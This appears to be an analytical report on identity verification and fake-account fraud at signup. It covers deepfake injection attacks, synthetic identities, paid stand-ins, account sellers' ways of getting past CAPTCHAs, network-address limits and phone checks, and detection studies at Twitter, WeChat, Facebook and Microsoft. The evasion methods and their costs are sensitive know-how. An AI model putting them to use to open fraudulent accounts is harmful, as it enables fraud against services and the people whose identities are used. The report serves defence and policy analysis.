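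A perfect score in these tests doesn't mean a product is unbeatable. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The score is also informative only if the test attacks resemble those that criminals use. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive algorithms for NIST on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. With false alarms limited to 1% of genuine images, the best algorithms missed no flexible silicone masks and no ordinary printed or replayed photographs. For two kinds of attack that NIST has not disclosed, the best algorithms missed 7% and 13%. Cutting the 13% to 1% would have meant flagging at least 20% of genuine people.

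No single algorithm was best at everything. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate ones, the combination beat the best individual algorithm against every kind of impersonation. A service could do the same, but it would have to pay several vendors for each applicant.

### How many genuine applicants fail

The DHS tests measured each step separately, but an applicant has to pass them all. Vemury's team combined the first-round results into more than 3,000 possible sets of three products. Only 5% of the sets let at least 90% of genuine people through. If three steps have equal and independent error rates, each must accept about 96.5% of genuine people for 90% to pass all three.

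The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, measured the whole process at once. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, by Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, reports on 3,991 people whom the agency recruited between August 2023 and April 2024. Each participant photographed their identity card and face on their own phone, wherever they were, and did this for five commercial products in random order. Staff reviewed each transaction by hand to keep fraudulent ones out of the results.

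The five products in the GSA study falsely rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of participants. The best entries in the later DHS rally would together have rejected about 4%, if their errors were independent. Technology may have improved, but ordinary lighting, older phones and unpractised users probably explain much of the difference. The GSA figures are the more realistic guide for a signup page.

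The rejection rates could still be too high or too low. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they had passed, so nobody could retake a bad photograph, as a real applicant usually could. Some products may also have rejected cards because they had expired. Both would make the rates too high. The results also leave out people who gave up before completing all five checks. Those people may have had more trouble than the rest, which would make the rates too low.

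In the earlier example of a million signups, a false rejection rate of 10.5% would turn away 102,900 genuine applicants. Even if the check caught all 20,000 fraudulent ones, only 16% of the people it rejected would be fraudulent. Vemury warned that organisations easily assume a rejected applicant was a fraudster, and that genuine applicants who abandon the process are hard to tell apart from fraudsters who gave up.

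The study also compared false rejection rates across demographic groups, using repeated random resampling to calculate how far a group's rate could differ from a product's average by chance. The product with an average rate of 15.8% rejected Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones more often than chance would explain, while another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. For two products, including the one with the lowest overall rate, all group differences were within the range expected by chance.

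However, those limits were wide. For the product with an average of 14.3%, a group's rejection rate could have reached 22% without counting as a disparity. Three of the other products came close to the upper limit for people with the darkest skin tones, the smallest skin-tone group at 576 people. Four of the five products leaning the same way suggests a wider problem than the single significant result does, although the findings aren't independent because the same participants tested every product.

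The GSA study can't show how many fraudulent applicants the products would have stopped. The agency submitted some known frauds so that vendors couldn't simply accept everyone, but Fatima and colleagues left those results out.

### What generative AI has changed

In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a recording or generated video directly into the software, which treats it as live camera footage. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* points out that the fraudster has replaced the signal on its way to the service, so the face in front of the camera doesn't matter.

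Defences against presentation attacks look for physical traces, such as the edge of a mask or the texture of a screen. Injected video has no such traces, so a service also has to establish where the images came from. Ngan and colleagues note that on personal devices, software can't readily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one. Device attestation can help by confirming that the app is running on an unmodified phone.

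Generative AI makes injection more useful because it can produce the video to inject. According to NIST's *GenAI*, someone can turn a photograph from social media into a highly realistic deepfake within seconds. Active liveness checks were partly a defence against recordings, which can't respond to an unexpected instruction. Real-time face-swapping software can respond, because the generated face turns when the person operating it turns their head.

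The same NIST project cites a 45% to 50% drop in the performance of AI detection systems when they move from academic tests to real use. That figure covers deepfake detection in general, so it can't be applied directly to identity products, but it is a reason to distrust the accuracy a vendor reports from laboratory tests. The DHS liveness tests measured presentation attacks, and NIST's 2023 test explicitly excluded injection, so a product could have the best score in both and still be easy to fool with injected video.

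There is less evidence about how often criminals succeed this way. Vendors publish large counts of the attacks they have blocked, but Vemury says they often depend on customers to tell them how much fraud gets through. Cruz Cain says Login.gov staff investigated suspected fraudulent accounts that had passed its identity checks and found signs of fraud in all of them. In May 2025, GSA used this finding to justify buying another layer of verification, and predicted that such attempts would become exponentially more sophisticated.

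This confirms that fraudulent applicants can pass a government identity check, but it doesn't show that they used deepfakes. The Login.gov process Cruz Cain describes includes no selfie, so stolen personal data and forged or altered licences would be enough to explain the accounts. GSA's prediction was also part of its case for spending more money. Generative AI has clearly made convincing fakes cheaper to produce, but the available evidence doesn't establish how much it has raised the share of fraudulent applicants who get through.

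### What the US guidelines require

NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, set three levels of identity assurance for US federal services. In the 2017 version, the lowest level required no evidence, and a service could accept whatever name the applicant typed. The July 2025 revision requires some proof at every level:

- Level 1 requires the service to validate the applicant's main details against a reliable source and take steps to link them to the applicant.
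- Level 2 requires stronger evidence and stricter checks. The applicant can complete it remotely, and face comparison is one of several permitted methods.
- Level 3 requires a trained representative to deal with the applicant in person and collect a biometric, such as a photograph of the face or a fingerprint.

After its first round of tests, DHS recommended choosing document checks with error rates below 10%, and NIST included that recommendation in SP 800-63-4. This limit is lenient for a service under attack because a check could meet it while accepting almost one forgery in ten. Yet only one of the seven products DHS tested in 2025 met the limit for both error rates. The guidelines don't bind commercial cloud providers, but a provider that voluntarily adopted level 2 would have few suitable document checks to choose from.

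### Signed credentials and borrowed ones

A digital signature removes the need to judge whether a document looks genuine. The issuing government signs the holder's name, date of birth and photograph with a secret key, and it publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but creating a valid one requires the secret key. If a forger changes one letter of the name or replaces the photograph, the signature no longer matches.

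Modern passports contain a chip with data signed in this way. The applicant holds the passport against a phone, which reads the chip by radio and sends the data to the service. A forger could copy the signed data without altering it. To detect such copies, many chips also hold a secret key that can't be copied and use it to sign a random number from the service, much as a phone's chip does in device attestation.

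The chip also improves the face comparison. It holds a digital copy of the passport photograph, so the software doesn't have to extract the face from a picture of a shiny page, which is error-prone.

A mobile driving licence applies the same method to a phone. The licensing authority signs the holder's details together with a key stored in that phone, and the phone proves that it has the key whenever the holder presents the licence. The holder can choose to share only some details, such as their name and country but not their address, so the service stores less data that thieves could steal.

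The EU Digital Identity Wallet is an app that stores signed identity data and other credentials and lets people approve each request to see them. Under the European law that created it, every member state was due to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. A provider with customers worldwide would still need another check for people without a wallet, and a forger would choose whichever check was easier to pass.

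A valid signature proves that a government issued the details and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the credential is still valid, so the service also has to check whether the owner has reported it stolen. The signature also doesn't prove who is holding the phone. A PIN or fingerprint lock makes a stolen phone harder to use, and a selfie compared with the signed photograph can catch a thief who gets past the lock.

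These checks don't stop a credential's owner from helping someone else get an account. The owner can unlock the phone, approve the request, take the selfie and then give the other person the new account's password. The checks pass correctly because the credential is genuine and the person in front of the camera is its rightful holder. The signature doesn't help because it detects changes to the data, and the owner hasn't made any.

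## What if the identity is invented, or borrowed from a willing person?

A fraudulent applicant can avoid impersonating anyone by inventing a person and building up records that make the invention look real, or by paying somebody to open the account. Signed credentials make it much harder to invent a person but don't stop someone from opening an account for pay. Nobody has reliably measured how common either method is, and the best-known figures for invented identities rest on much weaker evidence than their wide repetition suggests.

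### Stolen, invented and lent identities

Synthetic identity fraud means using "a combination of personally identifiable information to fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest gain. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, developed this definition with an industry group and published it in 2021, as the community bankers' association ICBA reported in *Fed issues synthetic identity fraud definition* (2021). Often one detail is real. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) gives the example of Sam, a 30-year-old copywriter with a wife and two children. Sam doesn't exist, but his Social Security number, which the US government issues to track a person's earnings, belongs to a five-year-old.

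In ordinary identity theft, the fraudster impersonates a real person who doesn't know about it. A stand-in is a real person who has willingly lent, rented or sold their identity so that someone else can hold an account.

| | Does the named person exist? | Do they know about the account? | Who is likely to complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | Yes | No | The person, once unfamiliar charges appear |
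| Synthetic identity | No | There is nobody to know | The lender, if it recognises the fraud |
| Stand-in | Yes | Yes | Nobody, until the account causes harm |

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Definition* lists billing addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and device data as details that can support an identity but can't establish one. Apart from a name and a payment card, AWS's standard signup form asks mostly for these supporting details.

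### How an invented person gets a credit history

Many companies confirm an applicant's identity by comparing the details with credit bureaus' records of people's borrowing, but applicants help to create those records. When someone first applies for credit under an invented identity, the lender checks with a bureau, finds no credit history and usually rejects the application. But according to the Federal Reserve, the bureau automatically opens a file, because the applicant looks like a new customer. The next company to check will find that file, so a match may show only that someone has used the same details before.

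The bureau also assumes that the first person to apply with a Social Security number is its rightful holder, so the real owner may later have to prove who they are. Fraudsters prefer the numbers of children, elderly people and homeless people, who rarely look at their credit records. The first three digits of a number used to show where the government had issued it, which gave lenders another way to check it. Lenders lost that check for new numbers in June 2011, when the government began assigning them at random, partly to protect them from misuse.

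If Sam eventually gets a credit card, a cloud provider will learn nothing useful about him from its card checks. The bank has his invented name and address on file and sends payment approval requests to a phone the fraudster controls. A strict 3-D Secure check would pass, since the person approving the payment is the bank's customer. The fraudster might even pay Sam's bills for a year.

Some people with good credit take money to add an invented person to their account as an authorised user, which raises the invented person's credit score. This is called piggybacking. ID Analytics, a company that sold fraud-detection tools, estimated that fraudsters use it for nearly half of synthetic identities.

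### Why there may be nobody to complain

A victim of ordinary identity theft sees strange charges and calls the bank. The child whose number Sam uses gets no statement and may not find out until applying for credit as an adult. The lender sees a customer who has stopped paying. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains that lenders often record the loss as bad debt and may recognise the fraud only when their collectors can't find anyone to pursue.

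Until then, the accounts look normal. The credit bureau TransUnion found that lenders had written off fewer than 30% of the accounts it suspected of being synthetic. The rest showed ordinary customer activity, and some of them probably belonged to real customers.

A lender could look for odd combinations, such as a 40-year-old whose credit history goes back only six months. The Federal Reserve warns that relying on this alone would also penalise immigrants and people who have recently left poverty or prison. Many of them already have trouble getting accounts.

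### Where the loss figures come from

The most frequently cited estimate of US lenders' losses to synthetic identities is $6 billion for 2016, which the Federal Reserve credits to the consultancy Auriemma Group. Auriemma appears to have inferred the figure from defaults rather than by counting cases. According to the Frank on Fraud blog post *Synthetic Identity Fraud Losses Are $6 Billion Annually*, the firm attributed 5% of written-off accounts and up to 20% of credit losses to synthetic identities. Card delinquencies were rising when other evidence suggested they should have been falling, and Auriemma believed that banks were mistaking invented customers for real ones who had failed to repay.

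Both percentages can be right only if lenders lose nearly five times as much on a synthetic account as on another written-off account. That is believable, because a fraudster means to use the whole credit limit. But anything else that raised defaults in 2016 could have inflated the estimate. The Federal Reserve also dropped the "up to" when it repeated the 20%, and KPMG's *Synthetic identity fraud* (2022) gave the six-year-old $6 billion as the current cost.

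Fourteen other experts, convened by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in February 2017, put the financial industry's 2016 losses far lower, at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to GAO's *Watching Out for Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2017). One said that a single state had paid about $200 million in unemployment benefits to fictitious people, a loss that would not appear in any bank's figures.

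Estimates of losses in 2020 differ just as widely. GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) notes that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston cited a study putting them at $20 billion. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* covers research by Datos Insights that puts them at $1.8 billion. The lower estimate covers only unsecured credit, such as credit cards, but losses outside unsecured credit seem unlikely to account for the whole difference of more than $18 billion.

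The closest thing to a count comes from the suspicious activity reports that banks and other financial companies file with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* found about 3,000 reports of synthetic identities in 2021, involving $182 million, compared with 222,000 reports and $36 billion for identity theft. These amounts include failed attempts, but GAO still considers the $182 million a likely underestimate of the true cost, since a bank can't report a fraud it has recorded as bad debt. The real figure could be ten times as high, but there isn't enough evidence to confirm that.

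The best-known detection figure is also misleading. In 2019 ID Analytics estimated that fraud models had failed to flag 85% to 95% of synthetic applicants. PYMNTS's *The Fraud That 85 Percent Of Fraud Detection Systems Miss* quotes an industry executive who presented this as the share of all synthetic identities that detection systems miss. The Federal Reserve more precisely describes the models as built to predict traditional identity fraud, so it is not surprising that they did badly on synthetic identities. The applicants were also only suspected synthetic identities. Some may have been real people, whom the models correctly did not flag, and the estimate excludes any synthetic identities that ID Analytics also missed.

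### Asking the agency that issued the number

The obvious remedy is to check a Social Security number with the government that issued it. A 2018 law required the Social Security Administration (SSA) to let financial companies do this electronically, and in June 2020 the agency launched a service called eCBSV. The company gets the applicant's written consent, which can be electronic, and sends the name, date of birth and Social Security number. The service reports in real time whether all three match SSA's records and whether those records list the person as dead.

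Sam would fail because the number belongs to a child with a different name and birth date. An applicant using a number that SSA has never issued would also fail. A file that a credit bureau opened after an earlier application doesn't help an applicant pass, since SSA's records don't depend on what people have told lenders.

eCBSV doesn't show that the applicant is the person named, and SSA forbids users to advertise it as identity verification. A fraudster with a real person's name, birth date and Social Security number would pass. In 2019 the Federal Reserve cited prices as low as $1 for a stolen Social Security number and $30 for a full set of one person's details. eCBSV may therefore push fraudsters from inventing people to impersonating real ones. That would still be an improvement, because it costs them more and leaves a victim who may notice.

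A cloud provider can't use eCBSV for its own signups, because the service is open only to financial institutions and companies acting for them, according to the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. SSA told GAO it was not considering opening the service to others, such as phone companies, which may not be subject to the same privacy rules. A provider could benefit indirectly if the banks that issue its customers' cards use the service. But SSA based its 2025 fees on only 21 participating companies, according to the Federal Register (2025), though some of those resell access to many lenders. A company that uses its whole package pays 51 cents per check with the smallest package and about 3 cents with the largest.

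Nobody has measured whether eCBSV reduces fraud. GAO found that SSA had set no goals or performance measures for the service's use or benefits, and officials said their main aim was to recover what it had cost to build. SSA agreed to set goals and measures. One measure GAO suggested was the yearly change in the rate of synthetic identity fraud that financial institutions report. This could mislead, because if eCBSV helped banks recognise frauds they had been recording as bad debt, the reported rate would rise even if there was less fraud.

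Most of the 16 current and potential users GAO interviewed described the service as a valuable, authoritative source. But ten complained that they couldn't tell whether a "no" meant fraud, a typing error or an alternative name. One company limited its use of the service because it feared refusing legitimate customers. SSA at first resisted giving more detail, partly because fraudsters could use it to adjust their answers, but the service now identifies which details failed to match. That should reduce false rejections, though it could help an applicant who is guessing if lenders pass the explanation on.

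### When the real person agrees

None of this helps with a stand-in, whose details, documents and face are all genuine.

The clearest documented cases come from US prosecutions over remote jobs. North Korea earns money by placing software workers with foreign companies under false identities. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong attended an online interview with the head of a Virginia technology company in March 2023 and showed his own driving licence and US passport. The company hired him for a Federal Aviation Administration project, and the agency authorised an identity card giving him access to government buildings and systems. A man in China, probably North Korean, then did the work through Vong's laptop. Between 2021 and 2024, at least 13 companies paid Vong more than $970,000 for work he had passed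 to people overseas.

The interviewer correctly identified Vong, although his résumé was false, since he had no degree and no experience in software development. The identity check confirmed who was in the interview but not who would be using the laptop, which the company needed to know.

More checks of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men, one of them a serving soldier, who let overseas workers take jobs and open bank accounts in their names. The scheme got through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, all more demanding than anything a cloud provider asks for. Companies paid about $1.28 million in salaries, less than 5% of which went to the three men: at least $51,397 to the soldier, and about $3,450 and $4,500 to the other two.

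Many similar schemes use stolen identities and are easily confused with those that borrow them. In a case from April 2026, a scheme stole the identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. A Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, managed as many as 871 "proxy identities", some of them used for accounts on freelance websites. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* describes these identities as stolen. A good selfie check would not have stopped Vong, but it might have stopped some of the applicants who used stolen identities.

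Banks encounter stand-ins much more often than these few prosecutions suggest. Money mules receive and forward money for other people, and straw buyers take out loans for them. FinCEN counted about 154,000 reports of such third-party laundering in 2021, involving $18 billion. There were about 50 times as many of these reports as reports of synthetic identities. The comparison is rough, because banks may be better at recognising mules, and some mules don't know what they are part of. But most of these customers had given their real names to banks that are legally required to identify them.

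Stand-ins are cheap for less valuable accounts. For example, the freelancers who opened 2,290 YouTube accounts for a client received 11 cents per account. Someone opening a cloud account for a stranger would presumably want more than that but much less than the soldier received, and an AI agent with money could make the same offer as a person.

An identity check still helps against stand-ins because it gives investigators a real person to question, whereas they have nobody to question when an invented customer disappears. Vong's employers had his real name, and he went to prison for 15 months. That risk can deter people from lending their identities if somebody investigates and the lenders know the risk beforehand, but it does little to stop the first misuse of an account.

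### Would personhood credentials help?

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give an applicant a credential after confirming that they are a person who doesn't already hold one from that issuer. The holder could use it to anonymously open a limited number of accounts at each service.

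Cryptography can limit how many accounts a person opens while keeping them anonymous. In one possible design, the holder's phone stores a secret and combines it with a service's name to calculate a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at the same service, so the service can recognise a second signup. Their pseudonym at another service is different, and the two services can't tell that both belong to the same person. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that an approved issuer certified the secret, without revealing which holder is signing up.

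Such a system would work well against synthetic identities if issuers checked applicants properly, since Sam could not turn up to collect a credential. It would also directly test whether an applicant is new to a service, which phone and card checks do badly. If each person could hold credentials from two issuers and a service allowed one account per credential, creating 10,000 accounts would require at least 5,000 people, rather than the 10,000 text messages needed with phone checks.

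However, the 5,000 people could all be stand-ins. The limit forces an attacker to recruit more of them, so the protection depends on what people charge. As with SIM cards, a buyer could spread that cost over many services. If someone accepted $10 for the use of their credential at 50 services, each account would cost the buyer 20 cents, less than the average price of verifying a US phone number.

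If someone lends a credential and the service bans the resulting pseudonym, the owner can't use that credential to open a new account there. People might therefore hesitate to lend a credential for a social network they use every day. But most people will never want an account with a cloud provider, so a ban there wouldn't matter to them.

An issuer could make lending harder by requiring a scan of the holder's face or fingerprint for every use. That would stop a buyer from taking over the credential and limit how many signups one person could help with in a day, but it would not stop a holder who is willing to be present, as Vong was for his interview. Requiring the scan at every login as well as at signup would be a much stronger obstacle, but it would also prevent a customer's software from running unattended, which is much of what people rent cloud computers for.

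Anonymity also removes the main advantage of checking a stand-in's identity. A provider that had accepted Vong's passport could give the police his name, but one that had accepted an unlinkable credential would know only that some real person had obtained it, and could not warn other providers about them.

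## Do several checks together work better than one?

Several checks stop far more casual fraudsters than one does, but they add much less protection against account sellers who are equipped to pass them all. For those sellers, each extra check mainly adds the price of passing it. Services have done better by comparing new accounts with one another, because accounts opened by the same software tend to be similar. Services can also limit what new accounts may do, though some attackers wait for the limits to loosen and others take over established accounts.

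### The arithmetic of adding checks

Suppose 10,000 fraudulent applicants face three checks in a row, each of which stops 90% of the applicants who reach it. If the checks fail independently, meaning that passing one makes an applicant no more likely to pass the next, 1,000 applicants get past the first check, 100 get past the second, and 10 get past the third.

Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 fraudulent applicants come from sellers who have the CAPTCHA solvers, phone numbers and cards to pass every check. Each check still stops 90% when measured alone, because it admits those 500 and another 500 of the remaining 9,500. Together, the three checks admit all 500 equipped applicants but only one or two of the others. The service therefore admits about 501 fraudulent applicants, 50 times as many as it would predict by multiplying the checks' separate failure rates.

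In general, if each check admits a share *a* of fraudulent applicants, a share *s* can pass every check, and the checks are otherwise independent, then *n* checks admit a share of

*s* + (1 − *s*)((*a* − *s*)/(1 − *s*))ⁿ.

The result never falls below *s*, however large *n* becomes. In the example, a fourth check of the same strength would keep out only about one more applicant, unless it tested for something the equipped sellers lacked.

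Adding checks also increases false rejections. In the earlier example of a million signups, one check with a 3% false rejection rate turned away 29,400 genuine applicants. Three independent checks with that rate would turn away about 86,000. The total would be lower if the same people failed every check, perhaps because they have old phones.

To measure *s*, a service has to test its checks together, either by sending the same applicants through the whole sequence or by buying accounts that have already passed it.

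### Accounts that had already passed

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account. The sellers rarely changed their prices and filled 70% of orders within a day.

Twitter's signup process then had three main barriers: a request to confirm an email address, a limit on signups from each network address, and a CAPTCHA for addresses that exceeded the limit. The sellers confirmed an email address for 77% of the accounts. They registered 79% from unique network addresses, spread over 164 countries. Since a fresh address didn't trigger the CAPTCHA, they needed to solve one for only 35% of the accounts. A seller with enough network addresses could therefore avoid both the signup limit and the CAPTCHA.

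When the CAPTCHA did appear, 92% of attempts from the sellers' addresses failed. This is a share of attempts, though Thomas and colleagues describe it as preventing 92% of fraudulent accounts. At a success rate of 8%, an account takes 12.5 attempts on average, which software can easily make.

Twitter's email check depended on other companies' signup checks. Hotmail addresses were used to confirm 60% of the accounts, and sellers on one forum offered Hotmail and Yahoo accounts for $6 per 1,000. Any fraudulent Hotmail account that Microsoft failed to stop could then be used to pass Twitter's check.

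The barriers still raised prices. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per 1,000, compared with $30 for those without, though the sellers who skipped confirmation may also have been cheaper for other reasons. Sellers offered Facebook accounts for about 10 cents each without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it. The researchers didn't have permission to buy Facebook accounts, so they couldn't confirm that these were real.

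Adding up the prices of the checks is therefore a better way to estimate protection against equipped sellers than multiplying error rates. An email address at 0.6 cents, a CAPTCHA answer at 0.1 cents and a US phone verification at the recent average of 26 cents come to about 27 cents. Phone verification makes up nearly all of that, so dropping the other two checks would hardly change these sellers' costs.

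### Patterns across many signups

Twitter's existing systems mainly looked for spamming, so they had little evidence for judging unused accounts. They eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant.

Thomas and colleagues built a detector that looked for similarities among each seller's accounts. It used the structure of names and email addresses, the browser description, the time taken to submit the form, and which optional steps the new user completed. A username made of a first name, a surname and one digit is ordinary, but hundreds of them registered at the same unusual speed probably came from one program.

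The detector matched 95% of the purchased accounts, and Twitter used it to suspend several million others. Of the suspended accounts, 0.08% asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent. The researchers therefore estimated that more than 99.99% of the suspensions were correct. This assumes that every genuine user would have appealed, but some may have left Twitter instead.

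The 95% is also an optimistic forecast, because the researchers measured it on the same purchases they had used to build the detector. They warned that the detector was not designed to stay accurate once sellers adapted, and the market began to recover quickly. Of 14,067 accounts they bought immediately after the mass suspension, 90% were already suspended on delivery. Of 6,879 bought two weeks later, 54% were. If sellers didn't replace suspended accounts, a buyer paying four cents per account spent 40 cents for each working one at first and about nine cents two weeks later.

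A detector that runs every day gives sellers less time to recover. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes one that the Chinese social network WeChat uses on each day's new accounts. It compares pairs of accounts, links those with similar and abnormal registration details, and looks for densely linked groups. Genuine users tend to have few links or none. The detector flags about 40% of new accounts, and manual checks by WeChat's security team found over 96% of the flags correct on average.

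If 4% of the flags were wrong, they would affect 16,000 genuine users in every million signups, or at least 2.6% of all genuine users. If a service wrongly flagged 2.6% of its genuine users and only 2% of its signups were fraudulent, most of its flags would be wrong. The 96% figure also doesn't measure how many fake accounts WeChat missed.

The 2025 survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* describes two systems, UFA and GUFAD, that need no labelled examples of fake accounts. UFA scores each account and each registration detail, such as a network address or device, by how unusual it is. It then passes the scores repeatedly between accounts and the details they share, so an ordinary-looking account gets a higher score if it shares a device with several unusual ones. GUFAD also looks for sudden increases in activity within fixed periods. These systems suit services that don't know which of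 their accounts are fake, but without labels those services can't measure how often the systems are wrong.

All these methods depend on fraudsters opening accounts in bulk. They have no group to find when someone opens a single account or pays one stand-in to open it. Genuine customers can also look like a group of fraudsters, as when a class of students signs up from one university network. AI agents could make this more common. If thousands of people use the same agent to open cloud accounts, those signups may share a browser, speed and sequence of steps, much as a seller's accounts did at Twitter.

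### Detection after the account opens

*Deep Entity Classification*, by Xu, Goossen and colleagues, reports that Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. Yet an estimated 5% of its more than two billion monthly users, or over 100 million accounts, were abusive. *Friend or Faux* (2020) gives roughly the same share for 2019 and attributes it to fake accounts that had got past the registration checks and made connections.

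The two numbers can't be combined into a detection rate, because the 1.3 billion accounts were removed in one quarter, while the remaining accounts had built up over a longer time.

*Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) explains why fake accounts that pass signup checks are hard to catch early. A second system that examines similar details will probably miss them too, until those details change. Other methods examine an account's friends and posts, but they work only after a fake account has made friends and posted, which is what Facebook wants to prevent. The study calls this the early detection paradox.

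*Friend or Faux* uses evidence that appears sooner. Fake and real accounts differ in whom they send friend requests to and how often people reject them, so Facebook can learn something from the requests before anyone accepts one. A fraudster has much less control over how strangers respond than over the name on the account.

Facebook later used the system described in *Deep Entity Classification* to look for abusive accounts that its other defences had missed. *Deep Entity Classification* estimates that this reduced the number of these accounts on the network by 27%. The extra layer therefore helped even after several others, but by the same estimate, nearly three quarters of the missed accounts remained.

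A cloud provider can't use the friend-request method, because its customers don't need to approach other users. It can look at how a new account uses the provider's machines, but a short crime may be over before the pattern is clear.

### Microsoft and Storm-1152

Microsoft combined signup checks, monitoring and legal action against a group in Vietnam that it calls Storm-1152. According to Microsoft's *Complaint*, filed in December 2023, anyone opening an Outlook email account had to solve several puzzles from the security company Arkose Labs, give a name and birth date, and accept the terms of service. Software also monitored accounts for signs of bulk registration. The group had still obtained millions of accounts since at least 2021 and sold them openly. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023), the group also offered training and customer support.

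The group sold one kind of account for 0.22 cents, with an expected life of 3 to 24 hours. It also sold CAPTCHA solutions for Microsoft's signup page at $2 per 1,000, or 0.2 cents each. If the group valued its own solutions at the same price, solving the CAPTCHA would make up about 90% of the account's price, while inventing a name and birth date cost next to nothing.

Microsoft's monitoring greatly raised the cost of keeping a working account, though the cost remained low. The group warned buyers that accounts would be "locked very fast". Keeping one working account available for 30 days would have taken 30 to 240 purchases and cost 7 to 53 cents in total, which is 30 to 240 times the price of one account.

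Buyers who needed an email address only to sign up somewhere else didn't mind if the account was short-lived. In March 2023, fraudulent Outlook and Hotmail accounts flooded the free trials of a major Microsoft customer and caused outages. The customer responded by blocking all new signups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which also shut out genuine users. Ten years after the Twitter study, a confirmed Microsoft address was still weak evidence that an applicant was genuine.

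It is unclear how many accounts the group created. Microsoft put the total at about 750 million, but CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services* quotes a company spokesperson's figure of roughly one million a week before the lawsuit. At that rate, 750 million accounts would have taken more than 14 years. The group may have created accounts much faster earlier, or the total may include accounts that Microsoft closed almost immediately.

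On 7 December 2023, a New York court let Microsoft seize the group's American infrastructure and take down four websites, one selling accounts and three linked to CAPTCHA solving. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* reports that signup traffic immediately fell by about 60%, close to the share of signups Microsoft had been identifying as abusive. By late January, the group had advertised a replacement site, citing its experience in AI. Microsoft seized that site in July 2024. Between the two seizures, the group created about one million accounts, roughly 97% fewer than it would have created at its earlier weekly rate.

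The effect lasted longer than that of Twitter's mass suspension, perhaps because Microsoft took away the group's sales websites as well as its accounts. But the two results measure different things. Thomas and colleagues went back to the market and found that several sellers had working accounts again, while Microsoft's figures cover only one group. A Microsoft investigator told CyberScoop that others in the region offered similar services, so some of the group's customers may have moved to them.

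The defendants never appeared in court. The *Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, signed in August 2024 in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, requires the companies that registered and hosted the sites to keep them offline. The companies must also take all reasonable steps to stop the defendants from getting around the order, for example by renting another network address. To do that, a hosting company has to recognise the defendants when they apply again, which may be difficult because they had spent years selling accounts in the names of people who didn't exist.

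### Quotas that grow with history

Under graduated access, a service gives each new account a small quota, such as a few machines or a limited number of emails per day, and raises it as the account builds a history.

Suppose an attacker wants to run 1,000 machines at once, perhaps to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker needs ten accounts if each new account can rent 100 machines, but 500 if each can rent only two. At the 27 cents per account calculated earlier, the lower quota raises the cost of passing the checks from $2.70 to $135, which would deter hardly anyone. The larger benefit is that 500 similar accounts are much easier to notice than ten. Quotas and pattern detection therefore work well together, because a low quota forces an attacker to register accounts in bulk, which leaves patterns to detect.

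Quotas do little against someone who needs only one machine, for instance to host a fake bank website. They also delay genuine customers with large jobs. A researcher who needs 50 machines this week has to wait or ask for an exception, and the provider has to decide whether to believe the request while knowing little about the researcher.

The protection also depends on what counts as history, because age alone is easy to acquire. The Twitter sellers had held their accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one seller's accounts had a median age of 323 days. Sellers advertised "pre-aged" accounts as better. Thomas and colleagues explain that services disable new accounts on weak signs of misbehaviour but wait for stronger evidence against old ones, so that they don't harm established users.

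Attackers can imitate ordinary activity too. *On Detecting Growing-Up Behaviors of Malicious Accounts in Privacy-Centric Mobile Social Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) describes accounts that behave like genuine users for a time, making friends and commenting on posts, before turning to spam or phishing. A service that raises quotas for active accounts without checking whether the activity took money or effort may be raising them for these accounts.

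Paid bills are more expensive to fake. If a cloud provider raised an account's quota only after the customer had paid three monthly bills of $20, an attacker would need $60 per account, or $30,000 for 500 accounts. The attacker could use stolen cards, but over three months the cardholders would have time to notice and dispute the charges.

A provider can also repeat a check before raising the quota. Only 47% of the accounts in the Twitter study came with the login for the email address used to confirm them. If Twitter had asked for a second confirmation, buyers of the other accounts could not have provided it. Sellers could have started including the email login, but some were reselling the addresses separately and would have lost that income.

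### Taking over an established account

An attacker can avoid signup checks and new-account quotas by breaking into a genuine customer's account. The customer has already passed the checks and built up an account history, so the attacker may need only a password or an access key.

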